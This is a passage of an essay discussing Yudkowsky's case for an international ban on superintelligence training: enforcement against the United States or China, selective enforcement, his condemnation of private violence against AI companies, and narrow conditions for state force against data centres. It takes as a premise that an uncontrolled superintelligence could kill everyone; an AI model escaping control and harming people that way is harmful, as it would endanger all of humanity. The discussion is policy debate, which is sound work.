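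It is also the hardest requirement to enforce. Domestic law works partly because the police are much stronger than almost anyone they arrest. No international force has that advantage over the United States or China. If either joined a ban and then cheated, the other members would have to threaten a nuclear-armed superpower. Announcing the threat in advance would reduce the risk of misunderstanding, but it wouldn't settle a dispute over whether the accused country had broken the ban.

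Two commenters on the essay raise a related problem. One argues that states don't always follow rules when they use force, citing the English Civil War, in which Parliament justified fighting the king by appealing to norms he had violated. The other, from Russia, describes laws that everyone is certain to break, so that officials can punish whomever they choose. An international limit on training could work similarly if powerful members ignored their friends' breaches and punished their rivals'. This would violate Yudkowsky's standard, but the standard alone can't prevent it.

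The anticipated-harm argument might also appeal to someone who wants to attack an AI company or its staff. Yudkowsky rejects private violence because it is unlawful and wouldn't work. If someone ruined one company, its competitors would buy the chips, and someone else would replace a lost executive or researcher. Violence would also turn the public and politicians against the cause. He compares it to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which would fail however certain the diagnosis was. He condemns the person who threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and says that leaders of the movement against superintelligence are begging their supporters not to be violent.

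Some commenters find this reply incomplete because it seems to leave open whether the violence would be acceptable if it worked. One notes that Yudkowsky has denied elsewhere that it would be. Just-war theory gives another reason to condemn private attacks, since an individual has no authority to start a war and nobody can hold him to the conditions for ending one. He also can't negotiate, demand inspections or offer to stop similar work in his own country.

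Yudkowsky's argument that such attacks are useless also applies to many attacks by states, since an American strike on a Chinese run would leave the American runs going. He may overstate the point slightly, because even a few months' delay could allow time for legislation, as one commenter says about peaceful local campaigns. But a delay that short would not justify risking war with China.

### Dangers that people can misuse

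Yudkowsky complains that some critics argue against the claim that superintelligence could kill everyone by pointing out that someone who believed it might use it to justify violence. He is right that this is a fallacy. Whether people could control a superintelligence depends on how it works, not on what a frightened president might do. Likewise, whether Iraq had weapons didn't depend on how the Bush administration behaved.

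The possibility of misuse affects how much we should trust people who warn of the danger. A warning from a government that would gain from its rival's failure is weaker evidence than the same warning from the rival's own engineers. We should be equally suspicious of a company that says its profitable model is safe. But distrusting a source only means we need other evidence, such as independent tests.

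The risk of abuse also affects what we should allow people to do. Someone can believe that superintelligence would probably kill everyone and still oppose a general permission to bomb data centres, because governments would often use it badly, just as someone can believe that murderers exist and still oppose lynching. But if the danger is real, a rule that always forbids early force could also lead to deaths, possibly everyone's.

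A much narrower permission might do more good than harm. It could require the attacker to have stopped similar training at home, admitted inspectors to its own data centres, published its evidence, and obtained the agreement of the other leading developers. A government would find that permission very hard to abuse, but also almost impossible to use against the United States or China, where the most dangerous runs are likely to take place.
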